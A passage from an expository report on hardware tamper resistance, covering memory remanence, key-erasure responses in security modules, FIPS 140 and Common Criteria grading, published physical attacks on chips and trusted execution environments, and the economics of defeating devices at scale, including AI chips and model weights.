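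Even at room temperature, the differences were large. With the power pin connected to ground, as in the 4758, the chips kept data for 12 milliseconds to 3.5 seconds. With the pin left unconnected, they kept it two to five times as long, and in one case for 13 seconds. The ordinary version of a 1987 NEC chip kept data for 12 milliseconds, and the low-power version for 65. A designer would otherwise choose the low-power version for a module that has to run on a battery for years.

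Anderson warns that a product may pass a remanence test with one make of chip and fail with the same make bought a year later. Skorobogatov attributes this to manufacturers, who presumably don't control how quickly their chips lose data because ordinary customers have no reason to care.

The evidence also conflicts on whether newer chips are safer. Anderson writes that remanence seems to have got longer as chip features have shrunk. Hoque and colleagues found the opposite in three chips from one manufacturer, where the chip with the largest features kept data the longest. Three chips are too few to settle the question, so a designer would do better to test the parts that will be used.

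### How much has to disappear

An erasure can fail even if it destroys some of the key, because an attacker can guess the missing part. Suppose m of a key's n bits are still correct and the attacker doesn't know which ones. The number of possible keys is then

n! / (m! × (n − m)!).

Skorobogatov applied this to a 128-bit key. If 115 bits (90%) are correct, there are about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible keys, and 10,000 computers that each try a billion keys a second would try them all in six hours. If only 103 bits (80%) are correct, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and the same computers would need roughly 800,000 years. He concluded that the memory should stay without power until at least 20% of its cells have lost their data.

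Waiting doesn't help if storing the key has physically changed the memory. *Tamper Resistance* describes a security module that had used the same master keys for some years. When it was switched on, about 90% of the relevant memory bits took the values of the old key, which was enough to recover the key. *Beware of Discarding Used SRAMs* (2022) reports a similar effect in ordinary commercial chips after artificial ageing, although the researchers recovered only part of the stored data. They recovered more by combining data from several chips, which is one reason not to store the same secret in a whole fleet of devices.

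Gutmann warns in *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* that use can leave traces of data in parts of a chip besides the memory cells. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes how the memory inside some processor chips can retain secrets when the device loses power.

The 4758's designers dealt with the known forms of remanence separately. Its cold and radiation alarms trigger immediate erasure, because either condition can make static RAM keep its data even when its power pin is grounded. To prevent imprinting, the software regularly flips every stored bit, so each cell spends about half its time in each state and develops little lasting bias towards either.

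Because chips vary in how long they keep data, Skorobogatov recommended testing samples of a chip before using it in a product. Testing every chip would take too long, but in his experiments the chips that drew less current kept data longer. Measuring current is quick, so a manufacturer could use it to find the unusual chips in a batch.

### Which responses the owner can undo

The 4758 erases its keys in response to only some abnormal readings. If the supply voltage is too low or the temperature is above the operating limit, the module holds its processor in reset until conditions improve. It erases the keys if the voltage exceeds its upper limit or the temperature rises past the higher storage limit.

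Other manufacturers make the milder response the default. According to Thales' manual *Tamper Events*, its Luna network module halts when somebody opens the chassis or removes the card, or when the temperature or voltage goes too far out of range. Only the security officer can then log in and clear the alarm, and the keys are still there afterwards. Customers can set the module to delete its contents instead. If the battery is dead or missing, the module deletes them whatever the setting.

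A second manual, Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions*, shows how a key hierarchy can provide both kinds of response. A Luna card encrypts its contents in layers. A hardware alarm destroys the key to one layer, but the card recovers that key when it restarts. If the security officer fails to log in three times, or someone commands the card to erase itself, the card destroys a different key, and the owner can then recover the contents only from a backup.

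If a restart can restore a key, the information needed to rebuild it must have survived in the module, so the key was not zeroized under NIST's definition. The response locks the module, and its security still depends on the remaining protections. In an older manual, *Tamper Protection*, Thales concedes that a well-equipped laboratory with unlimited resources might get through a stolen module's physical defences. The company relies on the laboratory not having the owner's password or electronic login keys.

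Entrust leaves more of the decision to the owner. After an alarm, some of its modules erase their unprotected secrets and stop. If the owner finds a harmless cause, they can restart the module. If they can't find the cause, Entrust says they should treat the module as compromised and have it destroyed. Another model resets itself to its factory state, and several holders of administrator cards have to come together to restore the keys.

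By contrast, IBM (2021) warns in the installation manual for its 4769 that triggering any tamper sensor, even by accident, erases the device key and leaves the module "permanently inoperable". Removing the batteries has the same result, and IBM tells owners to store the module between 1 and 60 °C.

IBM had tried to make the 4758 recoverable because it wanted to save hardware whenever possible. But a module that had erased its keys in a cold warehouse could look exactly like one that an attacker had opened, altered and reassembled. Smith and Weingart called the problem "basically unsolvable", because the only reliable way to tell the two apart was a secret in the protected memory, which the alarm had erased.

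They compromised by letting a trusted authority revive a module using other secrets that the alarm didn't erase. They accepted that a determined attacker could extract those secrets and build a fake module. A revived module therefore lost all its old keys and needed a new certificate, which could warn other users about its history.

Physically destroying the hardware makes repair impossible. *Tamper Resistance* describes military devices that hold their memory chips in steel cans and use thermite charges sized to destroy the chip without letting gas escape.

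| Response | Example | What remains in the device | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Luna network module, default setting | The keys | Downtime until the security officer clears the alarm |
| Erase keys | Luna network module, optional setting | Encrypted data and usable hardware | Restoring everything from a backup |
| Disable permanently | IBM 4769 | Encrypted data and hardware that won't run | A new module |
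| Destroy physically | Some military devices | No usable memory chip | New hardware, and a hazard to manage |

If a response can be undone, someone must have the power to undo it, and an opponent can target that person or their credentials. Permanent destruction avoids this weakness, but every false alarm destroys a device.

### Keys that disappear without an alarm

Immler and colleagues designed covers that avoid much of the erasure problem. Each cover acts as a physical unclonable function (PUF), from which the device rebuilds its key at each start. While the device is off, its memory holds no key to erase, so a frozen chip or a flat battery doesn't help the attacker. Cutting the cover destroys the key directly, so the device doesn't need a sensor to detect the drill or a circuit to react in time.

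A running device has to hold the key in memory, where an intruder could look for it, so it still needs an alarm and a fast way to erase that memory. The researchers' repair tests also showed that a small hole may not destroy enough of the key if the attacker can repair the cover.

An accident that bends or cracks the cover could destroy the key just as a drill would. As with an irreversible erasure, the owner would then need another copy of the data.

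### Copies outside the device

The backups that protect owners from false alarms also limit what erasing keys can achieve. Thales tells customers they can restore a Luna module's contents from a backup after its main key is gone. The 4770 lets users store their keys outside the module in encrypted form, and another module with the right decryption key could still use them. This suits a bank, which wants to keep its keys from a thief without losing them itself.

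Backed-up keys are a problem for anyone who needs the data gone everywhere. NIST's draft says that cryptographic erase requires destroying every copy of the key, and warns against trusting it on devices with backed-up keys unless the organization is highly confident about where and how it stored them. NIST says the final version, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, September 2025), clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

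It is difficult to prove that no copy of an erased key remains. SNIA (2024), a storage industry association, raised the question in a presentation about new drives that receive their encryption keys from outside. Even if the data on a drive are unreadable, a copy of the key could still be stored somewhere else.

The same limit applies to an AI model's weights. Suppose a company keeps 20 encrypted copies, each with its own key, and each erasure works 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one copy remains usable. The calculation also assumes the company knows about all 20 copies and nobody has made an unencrypted one, which erasing keys would not affect.

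## How tamper resistance is graded and tested

A bank can't easily check that a module will erase its keys in time, because a realistic test means attacking the module and probably destroying it. Buyers instead rely on third-party grades, most often one of the four levels of the US standard FIPS 140. To rate the threat, IBM sorted attackers into three classes, and the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, scores attacks by how hard they are to carry out.

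### The four levels of FIPS 140

NIST runs the FIPS 140 programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. An independent laboratory tests each module, and the two agencies review the results. They have validated more than 5,000 modules, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. US federal agencies that need cryptography must use a validated module, and NIST treats data encrypted without one as unencrypted.

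FIPS 140-2, the version in force from 2001, set these physical requirements:

| Level | Physical security |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-quality components, with no protection against a physical attacker |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, or locks that resist picking |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or hard potting; if the module has removable covers or doors, opening one erases the unencrypted keys |
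| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the unencrypted keys, plus protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages, or tests under those conditions |

A module is graded in several categories, and physical security is only one of them. Its overall level is the lowest it earns in any category, as Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999) explain in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. Utimaco's CryptoServer CSe, for example, reached Level 4 for physical security but only Level 3 overall, according to NIST's *Certificate #3886*.

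### The move to FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 took effect in 2019, after about a decade of argument over whether to adopt an international standard instead. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major technical changes. The new version refers to ISO/IEC 19790 for its requirements and ISO/IEC 24759 for its tests.

The top two levels are now closer in one respect, because Level 3 modules must either react to abnormal temperatures and voltages or pass tests under those conditions, which only Level 4 used to require. Level 4 modules must now have circuits that react, and can no longer qualify by passing the tests alone. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* adds that testing at the higher levels now includes defences against non-invasive attacks, which extract secrets without opening the device.

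The changeover has been slow. NIST began accepting modules under the new standard in September 2020. After 21 September 2026, all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list, so agencies may keep those modules in existing systems but shouldn't choose them for new ones. In July, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, had counted 285 modules under review for FIPS 140-3 and 234 still in laboratory testing. On 30 November, NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181 modules.

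Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December. As an example of certification delay, he cites OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which released a version with new algorithms in April 2025 and received the certificate about 19 months later.

### The first Level 4 validation

IBM's 4758 earned the first Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-1, the original standard. Smith and colleagues, who worked on the device, report that the laboratory had no fixed list of physical attacks and could try any it thought of, so the designers had to anticipate as many as possible.

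The hardest question was how small a hole the module had to detect. Read literally, the standard required it to detect a hole of any size, but nobody could build or test such a module. IBM, the laboratory and NIST negotiated a specification based on the best penetration technology of the time. The team later recommended that the standard state the largest hole a module may miss.

The laboratory also had to be satisfied that the module would react correctly to abnormal conditions. FIPS 140-1 allowed exhaustive testing instead of protective circuits, but the team thought such testing impractical for any device with more than one complex component. Learning to manufacture the sealed package on a production line was at least as complex as designing it.

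Level 4 also required a mathematical proof about the module's software. The team described the software as a set of steps and the transitions between them, then turned this description into a mathematical model. They specified the security properties that had to hold and proved that nothing the modelled system could do would violate them. One design goal was that an untampered module could always prove it was genuine, even if some of the software loaded onto it was malicious.

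The team used a program called ACL2 to check every step of the proof. A proof by hand would have met the standard and been much easier, but the design already looked correct to the people who had written it, and they might have missed the same flaw again in a hand proof.

They had expected to finish the model and then write the proofs, but they ended up revising both repeatedly. They also found that the model had to include power failures and tamper alarms as well as the software, because either event can interrupt a program at any point.

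The properties also had to account for time. A module that has lost power may be briefly insecure when it restarts, so the team had to prove that it would reach a secure state before anyone, including a hostile program inside the module, could take advantage. The team proved this and, in the process, found many security checks that duplicated others.

The full documentation came to nearly 1,000 pages, and the formal analysis of the software alone was longer than two doctoral theses. Some of the work did not improve security. The team lost about a month to problems with the tests of its encryption algorithms, and failed one round because of typing errors in the data format.

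### Between Levels 3 and 4

*Tamper Resistance* describes a "huge gap" between the top two levels. Experts could often break Level 3 devices easily, while Level 4 was meant to stop well-funded organizations. Anderson attributes the gap to how the US government adapted a six-level proposal by IBM engineers. The standard kept the first three levels and the sixth.

Smith and colleagues made the same complaint from the manufacturer's side. They argued that just potting a module could be enough for Level 3, while Level 4 might be too difficult and expensive for applications of low or moderate value. They proposed a "Level 3½" with an envelope like Level 4's, except that the smallest hole it had to detect would be 10 to 100 times as large. If Level 4 required a module to detect a 0.1 mm hole, the threshold for the new level would be between 1 and 10 mm.

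The standard never added a level between 3 and 4, but Anderson writes that many of the better commercial products from the 1990s to 2019 aimed for one, which people in the field called level 3.5 or 3+. IBM's 4758 is an example. Cryptsoft's copy of a 1999 validation record lists a version of it with Level 3 physical security plus environmental protection.

Few products have reached Level 4. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines. The change of standard has since made the count harder to interpret. IBM's 4767, 4768 and 4769 all earned Level 4 overall under FIPS 140-2, but their NIST certificates (*Certificate #3164*, *Certificate #3410* and *Certificate #4079*) are now historical. The 4770's Level 4 certificate, *Certificate #4558*, had an end date of 21 September 2026.

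At the end of November, NIST was still processing two versions of the 4770 and a newer CSe module from Utimaco under FIPS 140-3. Agencies building a new system may therefore have fewer Level 4 devices to choose from than in 2025, possibly none, although the hardware is no weaker.

### Three classes of attacker

IBM proposed its classes of attacker in a white paper that accompanied the 4753 in 1991. Class 1 attackers, "clever outsiders", may be very intelligent but have limited knowledge of the system and only moderately sophisticated equipment, and they usually exploit an existing weakness. Class 2, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialist training, access to most of the system and often very good tools. Class 3, "funded organizations", can assemble teams of specialists, pay for the most advanced equipment and recruit class 2 attackers to help.

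Anderson uses the scheme to compare products. A typical microcontroller should stop class 1 attackers, the early 4753 was meant to stop class 2, and the 4758 was meant to stop class 3. A good product between Levels 3 and 4 stops class 1 attackers and makes attacks difficult for class 2 and expensive for class 3.

Anderson considers the classes a bit dated, because they assume that skill, inside knowledge and equipment go together. Outsiders can now rent the equipment that once distinguished class 3. Class 3 now includes commercial competitors and university groups as well as national laboratories. Anderson's group combined mathematicians, physicists, programmers and former bankers, and some manufacturers gave it samples of their competitors' products to break.

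### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria deal with this problem by scoring each resource separately. Evaluators look for ways to attack a product and add up points for what each attack needs. The general table in the scheme's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (version 3.1, 2017) is as follows:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; one month 4; two months 7; three months 10; four months 13; five months 15; six months 17; longer 19 |
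| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access to the target | Unlimited or unnecessary 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialized 4; custom-built 7; several kinds of custom-built 9 |

The knowledge scale runs from published manuals to design details that only a few people at the manufacturer have seen. The access scale covers how long an attacker needs with the product and how many samples the attack requires. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred.

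The total gives the *attack potential*, or how capable an attacker would have to be. A score of 0 to 9 is basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high. To earn the top rating for resistance, a product must have no usable attack that scores below 25.

A hypothetical attack on a ticket machine needs three weeks (4 points), one expert (6), public documents (0), moderate access (4) and specialized equipment (4). The total is 18, so it takes an attacker with moderate potential. If somebody then publishes a tool that lets a proficient person do the same thing in a day, with easy access and standard equipment, the score falls to 4, even though the machine hasn't changed.

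The first attack on a product may be far harder than the second, and a single score can't show the difference. The smartcard version of the scoring method therefore gives separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it. The points for repeating it roughly measure how hard each further attack is, which matters most to someone protecting thousands of identical devices.

The scale also does little to distinguish between the strongest attackers. A project that needs several kinds of expert (8 points) and more than six months (19 points) scores 27 before the evaluator considers equipment, knowledge or access. That already puts it in the "beyond high" category, along with a project that needs ten times as many people for five years.

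### What certification achieves

The strongest argument for certification is that it makes manufacturers explain their designs to people whose job is to find fault with them. Any company can claim to comply with FIPS 140, but a validated module has been tested by an outside laboratory. The laboratory had a long list of operational tests for the 4758. The team had to work out what each test meant for its module, submit a plan and then demonstrate the test live, which included triggering every error condition.

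NIST publishes some of that documentation in a security policy for each validated module, although manufacturers can keep parts of the full version confidential. In *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, Hurst argues that customers can use these records to ask specific questions. If a policy names an old piece of start-up software, the customer can ask whether the manufacturer has fixed its known flaws.

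The 808bits article *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) is sceptical, but it still credits the programme with driving out a generation of bogus products and calls a certificate a sensible minimum for buyers.

### What a certificate leaves out

A laboratory can't test for an attack that nobody there knows about. In 1998 Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to work out a chip's keys from its power consumption, and FIPS 140-1 had no test for it. Smith and colleagues asked for the next version of the standard either to cover such attacks or to say plainly that it didn't. Anderson reports that years later, critics of FIPS 140-2 were still complaining about gaps in this area.

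A certificate applies to particular versions in a particular configuration, so it also excludes software added after the test. The 4758's first certificate covered its hardware and the basic software that controlled what customers could load. When IBM validated the module with another layer of software in 2000, its physical security stayed at Level 4 but its overall rating was Level 3, according to another record copied by Cryptsoft. Customers can also change the tested configuration. A sales engineer at a large HSM manufacturer told 808bits that over 90% of customers who buy modules with a FIPS mode turn it off. That is one person's estimate, but it shows that a certificate may be a poor guide to a module in use.

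The surrounding system can undo the module's protection. If administrators control a module with signed commands, its security depends on where they keep their signing keys, and Smith and colleagues wanted the standard to address this. They also asked how a customer could know that nobody had tampered with the module on its way from the factory. Hurst found that several validated modules depend on start-up code outside the certified boundary. Some of that code is based on an open-source program in which researchers at Binarly, a company he advises, have discovered flaws.

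FIPS 140 is also designed for devices that keep secrets, as Smith and colleagues pointed out. They wanted it to cover other properties, such as changing a stored sum of money only under the right conditions. An off-switch needs such a property because it must keep working as well as keep its keys secret.

Finally, a state may have methods it hasn't disclosed to any laboratory, or may have influenced the standard itself. Anderson notes that the algorithms approved under FIPS 140-2 included a random number generator in which the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had built a backdoor. A certified module could therefore use the generator as specified and still produce keys the agency could predict.

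The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a proposed standard for protecting AI systems against attacks by states. It lists as an open question whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is sufficient or whether AI developers need the type of equipment the NSA approves for classified information.

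## Physical attacks on record and what they cost

A certificate shows how a device performed in one laboratory's tests. Published attacks add another kind of evidence, because the researchers, pirates and commercial rivals who carried them out chose their own targets and methods. Some also disclosed what they spent.

The entries up to 2018 in the table below come from three works that Ross Anderson wrote or co-wrote: Anderson and Kuhn's *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note* (1996), *Cryptographic processors* by Anderson, Bond and colleagues (2005), and the later textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*. The entries from 2024 on concern *trusted execution environments (TEEs)*, processor features meant to keep a program and its data secret even from whoever runs the machine.

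The researchers themselves reported the costs of Battering RAM and TEE.fail, the first in a KU Leuven statement and the second in a conference poster, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026). The cost of BadRAM comes from the news site SecurityWeek. The other figures come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs.

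| Year | Target | Protection | Attackers | Time, money or equipment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Dallas DS5002FP security processor | Encrypted memory; an alarm input that erases the key | Markus Kuhn | About $300 of parts, a student laboratory, under three months | Recovered all the secrets of some pay-TV systems |
| 1996 | Ordinary smartcards | Little beyond resin over the chip | Anderson and Kuhn | $30 of tools | Exposed a working chip, ready for further study |
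| 2002 | A microcontroller | Ordinary commercial chip | Skorobogatov and Anderson | A $30 second-hand flashgun and a laboratory microscope | Changed any chosen bit of memory |
| 2009 | Actel ProASIC3 programmable chip | Defences against the attacks known in 2001 | Skorobogatov | A light detector sold to amateur astronomers; cost not published | Read encryption keys |
| 2016 | Apple iPhone 5c | Limit on passcode guesses | Skorobogatov | About five months; cost not published | Got round the limit |
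| 2016 | Smartcard memory | Typical security chip | Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods | A recent electron microscope; cost not published | Read the whole memory with about six wrong bits |
| 2018 | Vasco Digipass 270 login token | Battery-powered chip; no grade given | Skorobogatov | Laboratory methods; cost not published | Exposed the chip while it had power |
| 2024 | AMD's TEE (BadRAM) | Makers exclude physical attacks | Researchers from the Battering RAM team | $10 of equipment | Broke the TEE's protection |
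| 2025 | Intel's and AMD's TEEs (Battering RAM) | Makers exclude physical attacks | KU Leuven, Birmingham and Durham | Under €50 | Extracted protected data |
| 2025 | Intel's SGX (WireTap) | Makers exclude physical attacks | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Extracted a signing key |
| 2025 | Intel's and AMD's TEEs (TEE.fail) | Makers exclude physical attacks | Georgia Tech, Purdue and van Schaik LLC | Under $1,000, about 15 minutes | Extracted signing keys |

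None of these targets was a FIPS 140 Level 4 module. *Tamper Resistance* also mentions card payment terminals that attackers could compromise trivially, but gives no cost.

### Chips and smartcards

Before 1996, a European signals security agency had described the Dallas chip's family as the most secure processors on general sale, and manufacturers used the chip in payment terminals and pay-TV equipment. Kuhn broke the pay-TV systems and a code lock that Germany's information security agency had set as a challenge. He spent less than $100 on a circuit and about $200 on a connector.

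Anderson and Kuhn say that the attack didn't exploit a physical weakness and might count as an attack on the chip's protocol, meaning the way its parts exchange information. A tougher coating would not have stopped it. It still counts as a physical attack here because Kuhn needed the device on a bench, but it is better evidence about the chip's design than about its casing.

The $30 spent on smartcards paid for only one stage of an attack. Reading a chip's secrets usually takes much better equipment. The focused ion beam workstation, one of the most capable machines, can alter the wiring inside a chip. It cost several million dollars in 1996, but attackers could already rent time on one. *Tamper Resistance* puts the rent at about $100 an hour by 2020. Such work also takes time and spare chips. A Cambridge laboratory took two weeks to reverse-engineer Intel's 80386 processor, and its method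 usually destroyed about six copies of a chip.

In each edition of the textbook, Anderson revised the estimate of how hard it is to break a smartcard. In 2001, Anderson knew of no technology that could make a card resist a skilled and determined attacker. By the second edition, in 2007, such an attacker might need a year and more than a million dollars, and could still fail. Pay-TV companies and banks had paid for better chips in the meantime.

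The third edition, in 2020, reports that attackers were catching up. Most security chips had stopped shrinking at a feature size of about 100 nanometres, while makers of laboratory equipment were preparing for 9 nanometres. Chinese companies charged 30 cents per logic gate to reverse-engineer a chip, so a typical smartcard with 100,000 gates cost $30,000. That buys a working simulation for planning an attack, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier million dollars. But Anderson expected the full cost of cloning a card to fall into the tens of thousands of dollars and perhaps the thousands.

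A single discovery can also make an attack much cheaper. Anderson advised on the design of the ProASIC3 chip in 2001, and its makers built in defences against every attack they knew of. In 2008 another team used an expensive light detector to read keys from an outdated chip, but doubted that the technique would work on newer ones. Within a year Skorobogatov had made the technique work on the ProASIC3 with a detector meant for hobbyists.

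Commercial attackers seldom publish their budgets, but some clearly spent far more than the academics. When Sony put authentication chips in accessories for its PlayStation 2, rival accessory makers spent several years and millions of dollars catching up. The profits can justify such sums. Criminals who cloned a card that gave Portuguese farmers rebates on fuel reportedly made about $30 million in 1995.

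### Trusted execution environments

Cloud customers use TEEs to keep data secret from the company that owns the servers. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory and can issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of what software is running. Intel's versions are called SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Nvidia offers a similar feature, Confidential Computing, for its AI accelerators. Anyone who extracts the signing key can issue false attestations.

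Companies that relied on trusted execution environments often argued that physical attacks needed a controlled laboratory and expensive equipment. Chuang and colleagues cite earlier work that put the equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and say a hobbyist could do the same. They extracted keys from Intel machines whose security status was up to date, then passed the check for Nvidia's Confidential Computing while running programs with no protection. They also obtained the master key of Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million.

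Intel's official response, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists the processors affected. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4 memory. The TEE.fail attack affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6, which use the newer DDR5. It also affects AMD's Zen 5 server processors, despite a feature AMD added to block earlier attacks of this kind.

Intel says physical attacks like these are outside the scope of what its product defends against. AMD says the same and plans no firmware updates, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix for TEE.fail. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that the threat models for these products have never included physical attacks. Customers who put TEEs in the hands of operators they didn't trust were relying on protection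 the makers hadn't promised.

Flashbots, which runs one of the systems the researchers attacked, replied that the researchers had used a non-production copy in a laboratory. It said the attack was consistent with its existing threat model, so it had no need to change anything. That is reasonable if the production machines are in guarded buildings, but it means that the guards provide protection that some users may have attributed to the processor.

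Intel has indicated that it can't repair the memory encryption with an update to existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted this type of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its effect on performance. The server version uses a weaker form of encryption that can protect up to 1 TB of memory, compared with 512 MB for the older design.

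Operators have instead begun to check where a processor is. Some blockchain networks are starting to admit only machines in recognized cloud data centres, or only processors on an approved list. Intel has published a scheme that lets a hosting company sign a statement that it controls a particular machine, although the tools for it were not yet available, according to the Ritual employee's essay. The essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, which would make a $1,000 attack much more expensive for an outsider.

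They would do less against the owner of the building or a member of its staff. KU Leuven lists maintenance workers and government surveillance as possible ways to reach a server, and says an attacker could use Battering RAM without leaving a trace. The essay calls such attacks "loud" because several people would have to know about them and one might talk. Both may be right, since an attack can have witnesses even if it leaves no evidence in the machine.

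Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel. This is an obstacle for a thief but not for the server's owner, who already has that control. Physical access is not always necessary. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that a root secret was extracted from an older AMD server processor using only software.

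### Have researchers broken the best modules?

The strongest evidence that top-grade modules resist physical attack is still that Anderson's group failed to get through the hardware of IBM's 4758 between 2000 and 2005. *Tamper Resistance* goes further, saying that the best modules in banking and government withstand all known types of physical attack. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of the four Level 4 devices then on sale. They add in a footnote that somebody had broken an older IBM coprocessor, but don't say whether through its hardware or its software. Anderson's group did find flaws in the 4758's banking software, so the footnote doesn't necessarily conflict with the hardware's record.

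A hardware security expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) was much more pessimistic, saying that the security community had broken the guarantees of every HSM it had got hold of. If that includes Level 4 modules, it contradicts both Anderson and Petrie and Aarne.

Baker and colleagues' examples suggest that it probably doesn't. One is an Intel security chip that a graduate student broke with a laptop in 2020, despite its high security certification. Another is SGX. Neither is a separate module in a tamper-detecting enclosure. Elsewhere in the report, "HSM" means a region of a chip dedicated to security, not a bank's module with its own mesh and battery. The expert may also have meant guarantees of any kind, in which case the flaws in the 4758's software would count.

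The expert's statement is weak evidence about physical attacks on Level 4 modules, because it comes from an anonymous interview and the report names no Level 4 module. It is stronger evidence about security chips in general and about lower-level modules. Anderson writes that a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough to defeat a Level 3 module.

The lack of a public break is also limited evidence of security. If a team as good as Anderson's had an even chance of breaking a particular module, one team would fail half the time, but five independent teams would all fail only about 3% of the time. Five such failures would therefore be a good reason to think a team's chance of success was less than even. IBM's engineers and the certification laboratory also attacked the 4758, but they were less independent of the design process than an outside team would be.

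Few outsiders seem to have made a comparable effort since. Academics told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Petrie and Aarne found little public information about the tamper resistance of current Level 4 devices, which makes it harder for outsiders to know where to start an attack. Petrie and Aarne are also unsure whether the devices would stop an attack by a state.

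Laboratory methods have also improved since 2005, as Skorobogatov's work on the Digipass shows. The Digipass didn't have a membrane like the 4758's, so that work didn't break Level 4 protection. But because methods have improved, we can't tell from the 4758's record against 2005 methods how its successors would fare against 2026 methods.

### The first device and the ten-thousandth

Petrie and Aarne distinguish stealing data, which may require compromising a single device, from evading licences, which could require compromising thousands or millions. For example, a thief who wants a bank's master key needs to defeat only one module, while someone who wants to run thousands of AI chips without permission may have to defeat a lock on every one.

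The cost per device is

F/n + m,

where F is the fixed cost of working out how to do it, n is the number of devices and m is the marginal cost of defeating each one. The fixed cost covers research, failed experiments and special equipment. The marginal cost covers labour, materials and any devices ruined along the way.

Suppose the fixed cost is $1 million. The table compares an attack that costs another $5,000 per device with one that yields something the attacker can copy for free, such as a key shared by all the devices.

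| Devices defeated | Cost per device if m = $5,000 | Cost per device if m = $0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,005,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 100 | $15,000 | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | $5,100 | $100 |
| 1,000,000 | $5,001 | $1 |

The two attacks cost almost the same for a single device, but for 10,000 devices one costs $51 million in total and the other $1 million. At that scale, a designer who doubled the fixed cost of the more expensive attack would add only $100 per device to the attacker's costs, while doubling its marginal cost would add $5,000.

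Many pay-TV companies put the same secret key in every subscriber's card, so a pirate who broke one card could sell hundreds of thousands of copies. Spread over 100,000 cards, a $30,000 bill for reverse-engineering the chip would come to 30 cents a card. Breaking a bank card gives access to only one account, so banks could manage with cheaper protection. Anderson and Kuhn concluded in 1996 that an attacker who breaks a moderate number of devices should not be able to bring down the whole system.

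Giving each device a unique key doesn't solve the problem if other devices trust anything signed with any one of those keys. The processors in the TEE.fail attack had their own keys, but with a single extracted key the researchers could sign false attestations for any machine, with almost no extra effort for each one. A verifier can limit the damage by rejecting keys known to be stolen, or by tying each key to a known machine in a known place, but its operator first has to suspect that something is wrong.

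The marginal cost also depends on how often the attack succeeds. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and each failure destroys a device worth D, then the average cost of one success is

m = c/p + D(1 − p)/p.

Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100. If an attempt on a chip worth that much costs $5,000 and every attempt works, m is $5,000. If nine in ten work, m is about $8,900. If only half work, it is $40,000, more than the price of a new chip. This is a strong argument for even imperfect tamper response, which can make a large-scale operation uneconomic without catching every attack, provided that it destroys something the attacker needs.

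A country that can't buy AI chips because of export controls might pay more than the $30,000 price of a chip to unlock one it already has. Attackers would probably also succeed more often with practice, so the thousandth attempt may cost much less than the tenth.

Labour also limits large operations. If an attack took 15 minutes per server, 10,000 servers would take 2,500 hours, or a little over a year for one full-time technician. At two days per server, they would take about 20,000 working days, or a year's work for roughly 80 technicians. An operation of that size would be difficult to hide from inspectors, though a government that had openly abandoned an agreement wouldn't need to hide it.

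The defender's costs can be far larger than the attacker's. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so the defender may have to replace every device. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is 120,000 times as much as an attacker would have spent if finding the flaw cost $1 million.

### What published prices leave out

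Researchers usually report the price of the parts they bought, and sometimes how long an attack takes once they know how to do it. Both figures leave out the labour of developing the attack. Kuhn's attack used $300 of parts and took nearly three months of skilled work. At an assumed $10,000 a month for a researcher, the labour would have cost about a hundred times as much as the parts. According to *Tamper Resistance*, skilled people are now scarcer than either equipment or software.

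Existing access to laboratory equipment distorts the figures in the same way. The flashgun in the 2002 attack cost $30, but the researchers used it with a probing station (a microscope with precision positioning equipment) that their laboratory already owned. A university group with access to an ion beam machine may report no equipment cost, while a newcomer would have to rent one, which would add $10,000 for 100 hours at $100 an hour.

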